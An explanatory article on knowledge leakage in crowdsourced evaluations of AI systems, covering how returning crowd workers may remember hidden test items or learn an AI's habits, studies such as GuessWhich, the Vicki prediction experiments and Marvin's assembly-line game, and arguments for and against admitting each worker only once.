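# Knowledge leakage in crowdsourced evaluations of AI systems, and the effect of concentrated crowd work

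## How crowds are used to evaluate AI, and what can leak

A crowdsourced evaluation tests an AI system using people from an online crowd, who are usually strangers to the researcher and paid by the task. They may judge the system's answers, work alongside it, or take the same test so that their scores can be compared with the system's. Developers and academics use crowds to assess qualities that automatic benchmarks measure badly, such as whether an explanation is clear or a conversation feels human.

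Many of these tests assume that each person starts out knowing only what the instructions explain. People who come back may remember the test's hidden content or have learned how the AI behaves, in which case part of the score comes from their memory. Knowledge leakage occurs when knowledge gained in one session of an evaluation, or from other people, changes results in a later session.

### From posting a task to a score

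Most of the vocabulary and most of the evidence on leakage come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs that closed in September 2026. In Amazon's terms, a requester is the person or organisation that posts and pays for the work, and a worker is the person who does it. The unit of work is the Human Intelligence Task (HIT), a self-contained job such as naming the colour of a car in a photograph. A requester evaluating an AI system could post each rating as its own HIT or put a whole session into one.

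The requester writes the task, sets the pay and chooses a few settings. Amazon's *HIT attributes* include how long the task stays open, how many workers may submit answers, and which qualifications they need. A common qualification is the approval rating, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. CommunityData, a wiki with advice for researchers, recommends requiring a rating of 95% and at least 1,000 approved submissions, which excludes careless workers but also everyone new to the platform. According to the same wiki, Mechanical Turk had no default way to require different people across separate batches, so workers could return unless the requester added a script to prevent it.

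A worker who meets the requirements accepts the task and does it in a web browser. Requesters often hide a few gold questions, which have known answers, among the real ones. A worker who gets them wrong was probably not paying attention. Afterwards the requester approves or rejects the work, and approval releases the payment. Mechanical Turk approved work automatically if the requester did nothing for 30 days. A requester could add a bonus for good work.

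*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, tested whether an AI judge preferred the same arguments that people did. The study recruited 310 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and accepted only those with an approval rating of at least 99%. Each person compared ten pairs of arguments about banning single-use plastics. The survey took 13.5 minutes on average and paid $4, plus $1 for passing both attention checks. The 50 pairs in the study each received about 62 judgements, for a total of at most $1,550 before the platform's fees. At that price, a research group can afford to run a new evaluation for every version of its system, using the same platform each time.

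### The main formats

In the simplest format, people rate or correct AI output. For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 Prolific workers, paid $16 an hour, checked an AI's estimates of how strongly each piece of evidence counted in a legal case. They reviewed 435 pieces of evidence and adjusted the estimates for 229.

Choosing between two anonymous systems spares people from having to agree on what "four out of five" means. HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe, is a large example: 23,404 Prolific participants and 28 language models. Each participant picked a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges they chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The session took about 15 minutes,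 at £9 an hour. A statistical model then turned the choices into a ranking. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where η is A's advantage over B and ν reflects how readily people declare ties. The advantage combines the difference in the two models' estimated skill with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If the models are equally good for that rater, η is zero and each is as likely to win as the other. The equation has no term for how often the rater has taken part before, so a veteran's vote weighs the same as a newcomer's from the same demographic groups.

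Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, runs the same kind of contest with volunteers. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes, and the site then reveals which models wrote them, according to Arena's *How It Works*. According to its *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Some evaluators have a person and an AI play a cooperative game, then judge the AI by the human-AI team score, which measures how well the two do the task together. *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) describes one such game, GuessWhich, in which a person questions an AI about a secret picture and then tries to pick it out of a pool. A better human partner improves the team score just as a better AI does.

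Tests in which people guess whether a partner is human descend from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers for eight rounds each. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang. Each participant was the interrogator in four of the eight rounds and questioned four AI partners in one sitting, so participants get some practice even if they never return for another session.

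The last format is the human baseline, in which people take the same test as the AI. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT models to read two short answers and identify which one came from a machine. They measured sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing. When the machine answer came from GPT-5, people scored 0.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.09. A human baseline is informative only if the participants have not seen the test items before. When each question has one right answer, the test's makers usually keep the questions secret, but everyone who takes the test for the baseline also sees them.

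### Two kinds of leakage

A returning worker has already taken part in the same evaluation or a closely related one. A naive worker has had no earlier exposure to the test's items, its method or the AI. Returning workers can bring two different kinds of knowledge to an evaluation.

Item leakage means that a worker has learned the test's hidden content, such as a secret image or an answer key. Similarly, if a pub quiz host reuses last month's questions, the regulars win even though they know no more about geography than the newcomers. Workers who missed the earlier session can still get the answers from a friend or a message board.

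Leakage of the AI's habits means that the worker has learned how a particular system behaves, including its strengths, errors and style. Similarly, a driver who has used the same satnav for a year knows that it always underestimates the queue at the bridge. She leaves ten minutes early and arrives on time, while a stranger with the identical device is late, even though her device has not improved. In an evaluation, the worker might have learned that an AI is reliable about colours and very bad at counting, and ask only about colours.

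The distinction matters in practice because changing the items deals only with item leakage. A new set of secret pictures makes the old answers useless, but workers keep what they have learned about the AI. In HUMAINE, for example, Petrova and colleagues let people take part again in later batches and gave them new, randomly assigned pairs of models "to prevent learning effects". But 28 models make 378 possible pairs, so a new pair can easily contain a model that the person has already talked to. The labels "Model A" and "Model B" hide the model's name but not its writing style.

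Leakage can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. In a cooperative game, a partner who has learned the system's quirks makes it look better. When interrogators try to tell a human from a machine, those who have learned to spot the machine make it look worse. The system also looks worse when it is compared with a human baseline from people who remember the questions. An evaluator who knows that some workers have returned also needs to know the format of the evaluation to tell which way to correct the score.

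Both kinds differ from training-data contamination, a problem that AI researchers discuss far more often. Contamination happens when a test's questions and answers were in the model's training data, so the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Knowledge leakage instead comes from what a person has already seen. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, offered the site as a remedy for contamination, arguing that fixed benchmarks end up on the internet, where models train on them, while live users keep supplying new prompts. New prompts do help with contamination, but not with the knowledge of a voter who has compared the same models two hundred times. Likewise, recruiting people who have never seen the test doesn't prevent contamination, because the model may still have trained on it.

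### Where evaluators find people now

Mechanical Turk launched in late 2005 and drew more than 500,000 sign-ups, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, a former worker's account (Kauffman, 2026). That figure comes from Amazon's own documentation, and the company has not disclosed how many workers were still active (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Amazon stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026 and announced the shutdown on 25 August. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two Amazon services through which companies arranged data labelling and human review.

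Because of the closure, nobody can repeat the older experiments on the crowd that produced them, so their findings apply to today's platforms only by analogy. Records of which workers had seen which material have also lost most of their use. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), a page for researchers leaving the platform, says that no other platform can import Mechanical Turk's worker identities. The Next Web, citing an organiser of the workers, reports that many workers had already moved to competitors. Someone who saw a hidden test on Mechanical Turk can therefore appear to be new on another platform, and the requester cannot identify them from an old list of worker numbers.

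Prolific supplied the participants for most of the recent studies described above. Gordon (2026) reports in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, an article on Prolific's site, that the company admits 13% of the people on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass its checks, or about 7% of the waiting list. Gordon also lists repeated recruitment from the same pool among the causes of the decline of Mechanical Turk, a competitor of Prolific. Strict admission may well keep out bots and frauds, but it does not stop the people who pass from coming back, as HUMAINE's design shows.

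CloudResearch, which for a decade sold research tools that ran on top of Mechanical Turk, now recruits through its own platform, Connect, under the name Connect AI. Researchers can filter participants by hundreds of attributes and invite the same people to later sessions. CloudResearch advertises a return rate of 80%. A high return rate helps studies that follow people over time, but when a test depends on a secret, returning participants may already know it.

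The Next Web names the contractor firms Scale AI and Mercor, along with Prolific, as companies that now recruit workers to train models. It contrasts Mechanical Turk, where tasks pay a few cents each, with newer firms that sell curated workforces and expert annotation. Specialists in a standing workforce presumably work with the same client's systems repeatedly, which would make naive workers harder to find in such a workforce than in an open marketplace.

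Public voting sites rely on visitors rather than recruited raters. Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. By June 2026, its visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*), and its paid evaluation service for AI companies and other businesses had reached annualised revenue of $100 million. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a public model joins the ranking, but these need not come from 1,000 different people.

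Universities still keep their own participant pools. For *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test in Finnish, researchers recruited people from Tampere University's participant database and raffled four €50 gift cards among those who took part.

### The disagreement

Evaluators who recruit from any of these sources have to decide whether to admit people who have taken part before. Some would admit each person only once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did so because a worker who already knows the AI can bias the team's score, and they accepted that the number of willing newcomers would limit how much they could test. Others prefer people who know the task, since a newcomer may misread the instructions or judge erratically. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) required Prolific workers to have completed at least five AI evaluation tasks and to have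 experience comparing pairs before they could judge its models' answers. Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish experience with evaluation in general from experience with a particular test or system. The rest is about factual questions: how few people do most of the work, whether familiarity changes scores enough to matter, whether hidden information actually leaks, and what is lost by excluding returning workers.

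## The case for admitting each person only once

The case for letting each person take part only once comes from three papers from 2017 and 2018 by an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech. The papers are about AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Those systems are long obsolete, but the reasoning still applies because it does not depend on how good the AI is.

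One of the papers applied the rule in a game. The other two measured how much people learn about an AI in less than half an hour.

### A game with a secret picture

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built their picture-guessing game, GuessWhich, to compare two versions of an AI called ALICE. One version had learned only by imitating people's answers in conversations about pictures. The other began the same way and then practised a guessing game with a second AI, which rewarded it for useful answers (reinforcement learning). Earlier research had found that this extra practice helped when ALICE's partner was another AI. GuessWhich tested whether it also helped when the partner was a person.

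A game has three steps:

1. ALICE receives a secret photograph. The player sees a pool of 20 photographs that includes it, reads a one-sentence caption from another program, and picks the photograph that seems to fit best.
2. The player types a question, ALICE answers, and the player picks again. They do this nine times.
3. The player then clicks on photographs one at a time, starting with the likeliest, and the screen shows whether each click is right. The game ends when the player finds the secret photograph.

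The score is the number of clicks a player needs to find the secret image in the last step, which the researchers call the image's rank, so lower is better. ALICE often gave wrong answers, and the caption could be wrong too, so players had to judge which answers to believe. Anyone who already knew ALICE's weaknesses would have had an advantage.

The researchers found a typical picture for each of 80 categories of everyday object, then added similar-looking pictures to each to make 80 candidate pools. From these they picked, by eye, 10 pools of medium difficulty. Each Mechanical Turk task consisted of ten games, one for each pool, and paid $5 for about half an hour, plus a bonus of up to $3 for good guessing.

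The researchers kept recruiting until 28 workers had finished the task with each version, which gave 560 games. The mean rank was 6.86 ± 0.53 with the version that had only imitated people and 7.19 ± 0.55 with the version that had practised further (95% margins of error). If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time (p = 0.44). The extra training that had helped ALICE work with another AI made no detectable difference to how well it worked with people.

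The researchers also let bots ask the questions in place of people. The table gives the mean rank for each pairing.

| Who asked the questions | ALICE, imitation only | ALICE, with extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| A bot that had only imitated people | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| A bot that had also practised the game | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Changing the version of ALICE moved the score by at most 0.3, while changing the questioner moved it by more than 2. Although the questioners were bots rather than returning workers, this difference gives an evaluator who wants to learn about ALICE good reason to control who its partners are.

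### The "Knowledge Leak" argument

Chattopadhyay and colleagues let each worker accept only one task, which consisted of ten games with ALICE. They explain why under the heading "Knowledge Leak". Citing a 2009 count by Greg Little, they note that a small fraction of workers usually completes most of the work on a crowdsourcing platform. The group had also found in earlier experiments that people predict an AI's answers better as they become familiar with it, so "knowledge from previous tasks might leak to later tasks".

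The rule keeps players equally familiar with ALICE, which is enough to compare two versions fairly. Players still become more familiar with it as they play, and by the tenth game a player has asked ALICE 81 questions.

The argument concerns only ALICE's habits, not the secret photographs, although the photographs look like the greater danger in this design. Each game ends by showing the player the right answer, and every player got the same ten pools. A returning worker who remembered the photographs could have earned the full $8 without reading anything ALICE wrote. The one-task rule also prevented this.

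Returning workers distort a comparison most when they are unevenly split between the systems. If a laboratory tests two versions in the same week and assigns people to them at random, both groups will usually include returning workers. Both scores will be too high, but the gap between them will change little. If the laboratory instead tests one version in March and its successor in June, with the same pictures, only the June group will include people who have played before. The new version then scores higher even if it is no better, so the laboratory reports an improvement even if there was none.

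The researchers enforced the rule with a Mechanical Turk qualification, a label that a requester can attach to a worker. Their released code, VT-vision-lab's *GuessWhich*, attaches the label as soon as a worker opens the task, so the worker cannot take it again. The same label covers both versions of ALICE, so no one can play with one and then the other.

The strict rule of admitting each worker only once used up people quickly. Only 76.7% of the workers who started the ten games finished them, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues discarded the incomplete sets. To get 56 finishers they must have needed about 73 starters, so some 17 people used their only turn without adding to the results. The researchers had accepted that the supply of newcomers would limit them. Money was less of an obstacle, since base pay for all 56 finishers came to only $280.

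Researchers who study how people use AI still apply the rule. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from several AIs at once, recruited 365 people through the crowdsourcing platform Lancers and used worker IDs to admit each only once. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used Prolific's eligibility settings to prevent repeat participation. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) excluded returning Prolific workers, then asked people on arrival whether they had taken the study before and excluded anyone who said yes.

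*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions, applies the rule per game, so a person can test several games but attempt each only once. Human testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and played about nine games on average. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games, each game had ten first-time testers, from a total of 486 participants. The official human baseline counts the actions that first-time players needed to complete a level, and players who remembered the solution would need fewer. Applying the rule per game gets much more testing out of each person, but it also lets testers learn the general style of the games, so someone on their ninth game already has experience with the benchmark.

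### What fifty examples taught people about Vicki

The claim that familiarity helps comes from experiments with another AI, Vicki, which answered questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) argued in *It Takes Two to Tango* that people must learn an AI's strengths and quirks before they can work well with it. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) reported the same main results in a shorter paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, with 280 workers across all conditions.

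Vicki chose every answer from a fixed list of 1,000. Vicki was right 62.2% of the time on a standard test where people scored 83.3%, and many of its mistakes followed a pattern. When asked about the colour of a small object, it often named the most prominent colour in the whole picture. When asked how many of something there were, it tended to answer "2". It had no way to indicate that a question made no sense, so when asked about the colour of the grass in a picture with no grass, it named a colour.

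The experiments used two prediction tasks. In failure prediction, a worker saw a picture and a question and predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, the worker had to pick Vicki's exact answer from the list of 1,000, whether or not it was correct.

Each worker received one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 pictures, the first 50 for training and the last 50 for the test. Immediately after each training prediction, one group saw what Vicki had actually done. The other group trained without that feedback. Because both groups had equal practice, the difference between their test results comes from what workers learned about Vicki through the feedback.

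Workers predicted Vicki's exact answer 21.27% of the time without feedback and 51.11% of the time with it. In failure prediction, the group without feedback scored 62.66%, slightly better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting that Vicki would succeed. Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 percentage points, to about 76%.

Some of the gain in knowledge prediction took little insight. Always giving Vicki's most frequent answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, so a worker could have gained about 10 of the 30 points by noticing that Vicki nearly always said it wasn't raining. The remaining 20 points required finer knowledge. With "What time is it?", workers learned that Vicki gave answers like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and which kinds of picture led to which answer. With "How many people are there?", they realised that Vicki's answers depended on the general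 layout of the scene rather than on a real count.

The researchers had hoped that explanations would help too, so they showed some workers how confident Vicki was in its leading answers, or a map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced it. Neither made a significant difference. Workers learned more from fifty examples of Vicki's behaviour than from these explanations.

As in GuessWhich, Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each person take part only once, because participants' "familiarity with Vicki would leak over". They therefore needed a new person for every task, and the tasks were long for the platform, at about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 for knowledge prediction. They describe data collection as very slow and give this as a reason for studying only seven questions, so the rule also limited what they could learn about Vicki.

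### Why ordinary repetition may teach less

For anyone who tests an AI with returning workers, the jump from 21% to 51% after 50 examples is less alarming than it sounds, because the experiment was designed to teach and most evaluations are not. Chandrasekaran and colleagues kept the question constant to make patterns in Vicki's answers easier to spot. During training, workers saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier feedback, and they earned a bonus for doing well. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers for half an hour usually sees a different question each time, and nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

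The effect was also larger because the researchers matched the knowledge prediction questions with random pictures. Earlier work had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. A newcomer can hardly guess what Vicki will say about the umbrella in a picture without one, so the group without feedback scored low. In an evaluation where people ask sensible questions, a newcomer can often predict a good AI's answer by working out the right one, and so has less to learn.

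A variation on the experiment suggests that the knowledge is fairly fragile. Some workers trained on groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which Vicki had given the same answer, then took the usual test with single pictures. They did better in training than people who trained on single pictures, with 68.7% correct against 49.3%, but worse on the test, with 41.6% against 51.1%. A modest change in format between training and test lowered their test score by almost 10 points. A worker who returns to a different evaluation of the same AI faces a bigger change and has also had days or weeks to forget, whereas workers in the experiment took the test straight after training.

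The groups were also small. According to the 2017 paper, two people did each combination of question, task and feedback, so each average is based on at most 14 people. The 30-point gain is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

The experiment could also understate the problem. Its fifty examples are far fewer than a regular worker might see over several months. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention informal studies in which people who had learned to predict one model could predict another. If that holds more widely, admitting each person once per AI would not be enough, because experience with one system would help with similar ones. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence.

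The behavior of today's language models is harder to learn than that of Vicki, which picked its answers from a list and repeated itself. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people the patterns in a language model's failures and then asked them to predict its mistakes. Their predictions improved in 10 subject areas and got worse in 4. Since even deliberate teaching can mislead people about a modern system, a returning worker may be confident but wrong about how it behaves.

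### Four returning workers: an illustration

Neither GuessWhich nor the Vicki studies reported how many returning workers it would take to spoil a result, but the published GuessWhich figures allow a rough calculation. This calculation is only an illustration, and there is no evidence that anyone played twice.

Suppose that four of the 28 workers who played with the first version of ALICE had taken part before and remembered all ten secret photographs. They would click on the right one immediately and score 1 in every game, when the average was 6.86. The mean for that version would fall by

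(4/28) × (6.86 − 1) ≈ 0.84

from 6.86 to about 6.02. The gap that two such means need to count as significantly different follows from their margins of error:

√(0.53² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.76

If both versions of ALICE were equally good and started from the same mean, four people with good memories would therefore be enough to make one look significantly better. Three would lower the mean by 0.63, just short of a significant difference. In the actual experiment, the first version was already ahead by 0.33, so three would have been enough. If all four had been in the second version's group, that version would have moved ahead with a mean of about 6.31, but the gap would not have been significant.

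The example assumes perfect memory, which is unlikely. Workers who remembered only five of the ten photographs would lower the mean by about 0.42. A worker who found the picture on the first click ten times in a row would also look suspicious to anyone who checked, while one who did so five times might not. The threshold of 0.76 also counts each game as separate evidence, although the 40 perfect games come from only four people. A stricter test would average each worker's ten games first and require a larger gap, quite possibly larger than 0.84. However, researchers often treat each game or rating as separate, and those who do are the most likely to be misled.

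Knowing ALICE's habits would have a much smaller effect than knowing the photographs. As a generous guess, suppose that a returning worker who knew ALICE well could match the best bot's mean rank of 4.7. Four such workers would lower the mean by only 0.31, and it would take ten of the 28 to pass the threshold. The paper doesn't discuss the risk that players remember the photographs, but on these figures that risk is a stronger reason for its rule than the one it gives.

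### What neither study measured

Neither group of researchers observed leakage between sessions, because their rule prevented it. GuessWhich had no returning players to compare with newcomers, and the Vicki experiments took place in a single sitting. The case for the rule is an inference from what people learned within a session to what they would bring to the next one.

The inference also assumes that people who predict an AI better will work better with it, which neither the Vicki studies nor GuessWhich tested. The Vicki studies found that people familiar with an AI predict it better, and GuessWhich measured how well a person and an AI work together. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the link between the two for future work and suggested studying it with cooperative games. Better prediction seems likely to help in a game where players must decide which answers to trust, but a player could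 know exactly when ALICE was wrong and still have no better question to ask.

A later version of the game offers some evidence against a large effect. In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) had 69 workers play 1,469 games, about 21 each, over several sessions. They found no solid improvement in later rounds among a control group that played without explanations from the AI, and attributed this to the short sessions of five games and the variety of the pictures. The secret photographs came from a collection of 1,500, so remembering old ones would rarely have helped, and the result mainly concerns learning the AI's habits. It fits the calculation above, in which habits matter much less than remembered pictures.

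The rule also doesn't prevent players from learning during their ten games. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that players mostly asked yes-or-no questions, followed by questions about colour, and suggested that they might have discovered what ALICE was good at. Their results cannot confirm this because, in the released code, everyone plays the ten pools in the same order. If scores improved towards the end, nobody could tell whether the players had learned something or the later pictures were easier. Shuffling the order for each player would have separated these explanations at no extra cost.

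Other researchers have dealt with learning inside a session more directly. In *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), ten students gave hints to an AI in a card game and got no feedback on how it used them, so they had nothing to learn from. That would not work in GuessWhich, where ALICE has to answer before the player can ask the next question. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 participants play the cooperative card game Hanabi, four games with one AI and four with another, and left the first game with each out of the analysis. The remaining scores measure how the AI performs with people who have had a little practice with it. This is closer to everyday use than a first meeting, but it does not show how well the AI works with a stranger.

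## The case for keeping experienced workers

If every evaluator is a beginner, the score measures how an AI system performs with beginners. Most people who rely on an AI have used it many times, so experienced workers may represent them better. Experienced workers may also judge more accurately. Replacing them costs money and takes income from people who did good work.

### Real users learn when to trust the AI

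A doctor who has used a diagnostic program for a year knows roughly which patients it misdiagnoses. First-time users lack that knowledge, so a test with them can underestimate how well the program works in her hospital.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people acquire this knowledge. Mechanical Turk workers played an assembly-line game in which they decided whether each passing object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers saw the result after every choice.

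The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so workers could not get better at inspecting them and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Most of that worker's bad decisions came before round 45. On average, workers' earnings also moved closer to the best possible as the game went on.

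How much people learned depended on the pattern of Marvin's errors. Workers earned less when the errors followed two rules instead of one. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time if Marvin was wrong about most small circles but never about anything else, but it stayed close to 50% if Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. Some of the discarded workers may have been honest but slow to learn, so the results probably make learning look a little easier than it was.

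Learning to predict the AI clearly helped people work with it in Marvin's game, unlike in the Vicki studies, but predicting the AI was the only way to do well in that game. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* describes a less restrictive game in which players who won more often also had better estimates of the AI's abilities. This is only a correlation, and the players may have learned what the AI could do by winning.

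### Updates can hurt experienced users

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of another study by Bansal and colleagues, describes an experiment in which workers played 150 rounds of the same kind of game. At round 75, the researchers replaced an AI that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. Team performance improved if the new AI stayed right wherever the old one had been right, but fell if it made errors in new places, even though it was more accurate overall.

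The payoffs from Marvin's game show how this can happen. Suppose an experienced player knows exactly which 20% of objects the old version gets wrong, while a newcomer accepts every recommendation. The table gives their average earnings per object after the update, before either has learned anything about the new version.

| Version of the AI | Newcomer | Player who knows the old version |
|---|---|---|
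| Old, 80% accurate | 0 cents | 3.2 cents |
| New, 85% accurate, no new errors | 1.0 cent | 3.2 cents |
| New, 85% accurate, all errors in new places | 1.0 cent | 0.2 cents |

In the last row, the experienced player still overrides the AI on the 20% of objects that used to be trouble, where it is now right. The player accepts the other 80%, which include all the new errors:

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2

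A test with newcomers would show an improvement from 0 to 1 cent, and the developer would release an update that made existing users lose nearly everything they earned. This is an extreme case, since a real update would usually keep some of the old errors, but a test restricted to newcomers cannot detect any loss to existing users.

The example also shows that returning workers can make a new version look worse rather than better if they have learned how the previous one behaves. In the last row, they do worse than people who have never seen either version.

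### Regular workers may not resemble regular users

Supporters of the one-session rule can reply that Bansal and colleagues could study practice without returning workers. Everyone learned during the game, so the researchers knew how many rounds each person had played. In an open task, though, one returning worker may have used the AI twice and another two hundred times. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, criticises most research for reducing people's past experience with language models to a few coarse categories, and "new" and "returning" would also be coarse categories.

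Researchers can also bring people back on a fixed schedule. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind recruited 992 people to ask a language model for advice every day for five days. The study compared an ordinary model with two that adapted to the user, and found that repeated exposure, not personalisation, drove several of the changes over time. Evaluators who want to know how an AI performs with practised users could copy this design and report each day's score.

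Frequent users may differ from others for reasons besides experience, which is a harder problem for the argument. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) compared people who had signed up for its assistant Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, and about 4 points more likely after adjusting for the task, the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but notes that early adopters were self-selected and that people who got poor results may have left.

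Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, avoided that difficulty by following the same people over time. They analysed the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individuals barely changed, with their messages becoming 6–10% more complex and their task completion rising by no more than 2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations.

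If the same holds for crowds, keeping the regulars selects unusual people who were probably better with AI from the start, so it doesn't show how an average user performs after practice. But the finding weakens the case for excluding regulars too, because people who change so little can't carry much from one session to the next.

But Hicke and Tomlinson measured only broad features of behaviour. A language model decided whether each task was complete, and when two people checked a sample of conversations, they agreed with each other on only 62% of them. A user could also write the same kinds of message for six months while learning which answers to distrust, the skill that mattered in Marvin's game.

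### Do experienced people judge better?

One argument for keeping experienced workers is that newcomers don't yet know what good and bad output look like. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated short stories based on the same 200 prompts, some posted by people on Reddit and others written by GPT-2, an early language model. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was.

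GPT-2 often wandered away from the prompt, so relevance should have been easy to judge. The table gives the mean ratings for relevance.

| Raters | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one type of story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both types side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one type of story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same human-written stories on three days, which is why those ratings are given as a range. They let each worker take part in only one experiment, so the raters were different each day. Average relevance was 3.71 on two of the days and 3.46 on the third, although the requirements for workers had not changed. That day, the crowd rated human writing about as relevant as GPT-2's. Keeping the same raters might have made the results steadier, but the researchers did not test this.

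The teachers said they needed to read 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled, but most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. A strict limit on participation could therefore remove people just as they become useful.

The teachers' advantage may have had little to do with practice. They were trained in language teaching and had spent years marking students' work. They also rated all the human-written stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so nobody can separate the effect of having done the task before from the effect of being a teacher. Crowd workers did much better when they saw both types of story together, and these were new workers, so a better task design achieved much of what experience was supposed to provide.

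General crowd-work experience helped very little. Requiring at least 1,000 approved tasks made no notable difference to the ratings. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, too little time for careful reading. When Karpinska and colleagues required 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, the figure was still 35%. Some of the fastest workers were also among those who rated the most stories.

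Other researchers responded by choosing their evaluators more carefully. *RankGen* (2022), which presents a system for improving generated text, used freelancers with experience of writing, teaching or editing in English, citing the poor quality of Mechanical Turk ratings. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes a wider move from crowds to experts and trained raters. This supports recruiting people with relevant skills, but not necessarily people who have taken the same test before.

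Newcomers can also practise at the start of a session. At the teachers' pace of about 70 seconds per story, 10 to 20 warm-up stories would take 12 to 23 minutes. That is reasonable for someone who will rate hundreds of stories but a long time for someone who will rate five.

### Frequent users can recognise AI writing

The strongest evidence that experience improves judgement comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each article in a set. The first test had 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four people who never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, did barely better than chance. Five people who often used them for writing and editing were right about 95% of the time.

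| | Four people without that experience | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they took for AI | about 52% | about 3% |

The frequent users had learned a good deal about the AI's style. They recognised words that it overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy vocabulary. Across five tests, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They received no training, and nobody told them which answers were right.

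The group sizes and selection method make the comparison less clear than these percentages suggest. Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge in a pilot study and then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds. Five of the ten passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60 articles. The 95% average therefore comes from the same articles used to choose the group. Most of the group still did very well in later tests on new articles, so their skill was real. But six of the ten candidates did not qualify, so using AI often for writing does not reliably make someone an expert.

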